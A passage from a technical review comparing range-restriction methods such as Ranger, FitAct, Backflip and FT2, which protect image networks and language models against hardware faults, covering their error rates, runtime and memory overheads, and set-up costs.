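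FmapAvg replaces each out-of-range value with the average of the values at the same position in the layer's undamaged feature maps. It worked about as well as zeroing against faulty weights, which often leave other maps in the layer intact. It was less effective against ten faulty activations.

These SDC rates leave out runs in which any layer produced infinity or "not a number". With ten faulty weights, range restriction reduced the share of such runs in ResNet-50 from 15 to 0.2 per cent, but the share stayed at 22 per cent in VGG-16 and 26 per cent in AlexNet. Some of those runs might still have given the right answer, since a later check could have replaced the infinity, but a system that stops whenever it detects such a value would often be unavailable.

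### How serious the remaining errors are

Some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. Geissler and colleagues tested for dangerous errors in the ResNet-50 they had retrained to sort traffic-camera images into 11 classes, such as pedestrian, bicycle and car. They counted an error as dangerous if the network mistook something for a less vulnerable class, such as a pedestrian for a car or a car for background.

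Faulty weights most often made the network predict a car, which was usually harmless by this definition, while faulty activations most often made it predict background, which was always dangerous. Range restriction kept the proportion of errors that were dangerous about the same or lowered it. The most common dangerous error under weight faults was classifying a pedestrian as a car, and zeroing and Backflip prevented more than 99 per cent of those cases.

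### Replacement values in language models

Sun and colleagues chose saturating over zeroing for FT2 to preserve correct outliers. They claim that the choice hardly matters in image networks, where bounds are close to 0. The results for faulty weights contradict this, since VGG-16 had bounds of up to 360 and zeroing protected it much better than saturating did.

FT2 itself replaces "not a number" with 0. Sun and colleagues found that this does little harm, because shortcut connections carry an undamaged copy of earlier information past the affected layers. For the same reason, setting a faulty outlier to 0 should often do little harm. The case for saturating in language models therefore depends mainly on how often correct values cross the bounds. Sun and colleagues tested only calculation faults, so it is unclear which rule would work better in these models when weights are faulty.

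A designer can also use different rules in different layers. For example, Syed and colleagues built a hybrid for Lite-DETR that zeroes out-of-range values at activation layers and saturates them at linear layers.

### Why operation counts mislead

Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53 per cent, with increases ranging from 0.10 per cent in VGG16 to 1.58 per cent in SqueezeNet. Chen and colleagues use this as their main measure of overhead because it doesn't depend on the hardware. On their graphics processors, however, the average time per input rose by 2.4 per cent, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, which is more than four times the average percentage increase in operations.

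The reason is probably that moving data also takes time. VGG16's second convolution produces about 3.2 million numbers (224 × 224 × 64). Each one requires 576 multiplications and about as many additions, while saturating it requires two comparisons, so the check adds 0.17 per cent to the layer's operations. But a separate check has to read all 3.2 million numbers from memory and write them back, which moves about 26 megabytes.

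On a processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second and moves 600 gigabytes per second, the convolution takes about 0.37 milliseconds and the check about 0.04, or 12 per cent as long. Later layers produce fewer numbers and do more work for each one, so the check adds a much smaller percentage over the whole network.

Merging the check into the convolution would avoid most of this cost, because the processor could limit each number before writing it to memory. ReLU already compares every number with 0, so a merged version needs only one more comparison:

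min(max(x, 0), T)

If the software instead runs Ranger's minimum and maximum operations one after the other, it reads and writes the numbers twice.

The software can also make one replacement rule look slower than another. In PyTorch, saturating takes a single built-in operation, while zeroing takes three. Two find the values above and below the bounds, and the third sets them to 0. Geissler and colleagues therefore did not compare measured times. Because FmapRescale needs the most operations, they expected it to be the slowest rule, followed by FmapAvg and Backflip.

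### Measured delays

FitAct takes longer than a simple limit because its smooth cut-off requires an exponential and a division for each activation. The processor also has to read a separate bound for every neuron. *FitAct* gives these measurements for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Time with ReLU | Time with FitAct | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.82 ms | 10.87 ms | 10.7% | 5.3% |
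| VGG-16 | 5.32 ms | 5.60 ms | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| AlexNet | 3.04 ms | 3.18 ms | 4.5% | 0.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the extra time ranged from 6.0 to 11.1 per cent. A hard cut-off at the trained bounds would avoid computing the exponential, but it would change activations near the bounds, so a designer would need to test the accuracy again.

Any of these delays could be acceptable in a self-driving car. The object detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per frame has another 7.5 available. If it slowed down by the same percentages, Ranger would add about 0.6 milliseconds and FitAct at most 2.8. Chen and colleagues cite a method that repeats only the most vulnerable calculations. It prevents about 60 per cent of failures but increases running time by 30 per cent, which would add slightly more than the 7.5 milliseconds available.

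For language models, FT2 has an average slowdown of 3.42 per cent. Sun and colleagues achieved this partly by limiting values and replacing NaNs ("not a number") in one operation, which required changing fewer than 20 lines of PyTorch's code. They also protected only the critical layers, which are three of the six linear layers in each OPT block and four of the seven in each Llama-2 block. They report that protecting every layer has an overhead of "nearly 2×", which probably means nearly twice FT2's overhead rather than twice the model's running time.

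When a language model generates one token at a time, each check covers only a few thousand numbers, so much of the delay may come from starting the checks rather than doing the arithmetic. Llama-2-7B has 128 protected layers, four in each of its 32 blocks. If we assume, for illustration, that starting each check takes 5 microseconds and generating a token takes 20 milliseconds, the checks add 0.64 milliseconds per token, or 3.2 per cent.

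The bounds take up almost no memory. Two 16-bit bounds for each of the 128 layers need 512 bytes, which matches the top of the 288 to 512 byte range in Sun and colleagues' conference slides.

Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice, which would check the stage that FT2 leaves largely unprotected. The second calculation reuses the keys and values saved from the prompt and processes only the last prompt token again, so the time to the first token increased by only 3.37 per cent. The method caught 82.20 per cent of faults. It only detects errors, so the system has to repeat the calculation when the two results differ. A fault that has corrupted the saved keys or values could affect both results and go unnoticed.

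### Set-up costs

Profiling to find an observed maximum or a percentile requires running the network once on each sample input, without labels. This took Chen and colleagues about an hour for VGG16. Inserting the limits took 1 to 320 seconds per network on a laptop, and 46 seconds on average.

Searching for thresholds with injected faults takes many more runs. Suppose a search like the one by Hoang and colleagues tests four thresholds in each of ten rounds, at five fault rates, with 50 random fault patterns per rate and 1,000 images per pattern. For one layer, it then has to process

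4 × 10 × 5 × 50 × 1,000 = 10 million images

Searching for thresholds for AlexNet's seven ReLU layers would require 70 million inferences, almost 400 times as many as Ranger used to profile VGG16. Reusing scores from earlier rounds could save up to about half of this work. The search needs few different images, but they must have labels, because each score depends on the network's accuracy.

Training the bounds can be faster than searching for them. In *FitAct*, the second training stage on CIFAR-10 took about 21 minutes for ResNet-50, 4 for VGG-16 and 1 for AlexNet, compared with 340, 60 and 17 minutes to train the original networks.

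Even simple profiling can take days for language models. Sun and colleagues used 26,000 questions to profile a question-answering model. Their longest profiling run took 217.5 hours on an A100 processor and 36.7 hours on the newer H100.

| Method | Threshold | Replacement | Data needed | Set-up | Cost during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Observed range of each layer | Bound | 20% of training data, no labels | About an hour for VGG16 | 0.53% more operations, 2.4% more time |
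| Ranger with a percentile | 99.9th percentile in the steering test | Bound | Same as Ranger | One profiling run | Same checks as Ranger, but 41% higher RMSE in the steering test |
| Backflip | Observed range of each layer | 0, 2 or the bound | About 143,000 images for ImageNet, no labels | One profiling run | No timing published; more operations than Ranger |
| FT-ClipAct | Search with injected faults | 0 | Small part of the validation set, with labels | Many fault-injection runs per layer | No timing published |
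| FitAct | Trained for each neuron | Close to 0, through a smooth cut-off | Training data with labels | 1 to 21 minutes on CIFAR-10 | 4.5–11.1% more time, 0.6–5.4% more memory |
| Global Clipper | Observed range of each layer | 0 | 20% of training data, no labels | One profiling run | No timing published |
| FT2 | Twice the range seen up to the first token | Bound, or 0 for "not a number" | None in advance | None | 3.42% more time, up to 512 bytes |
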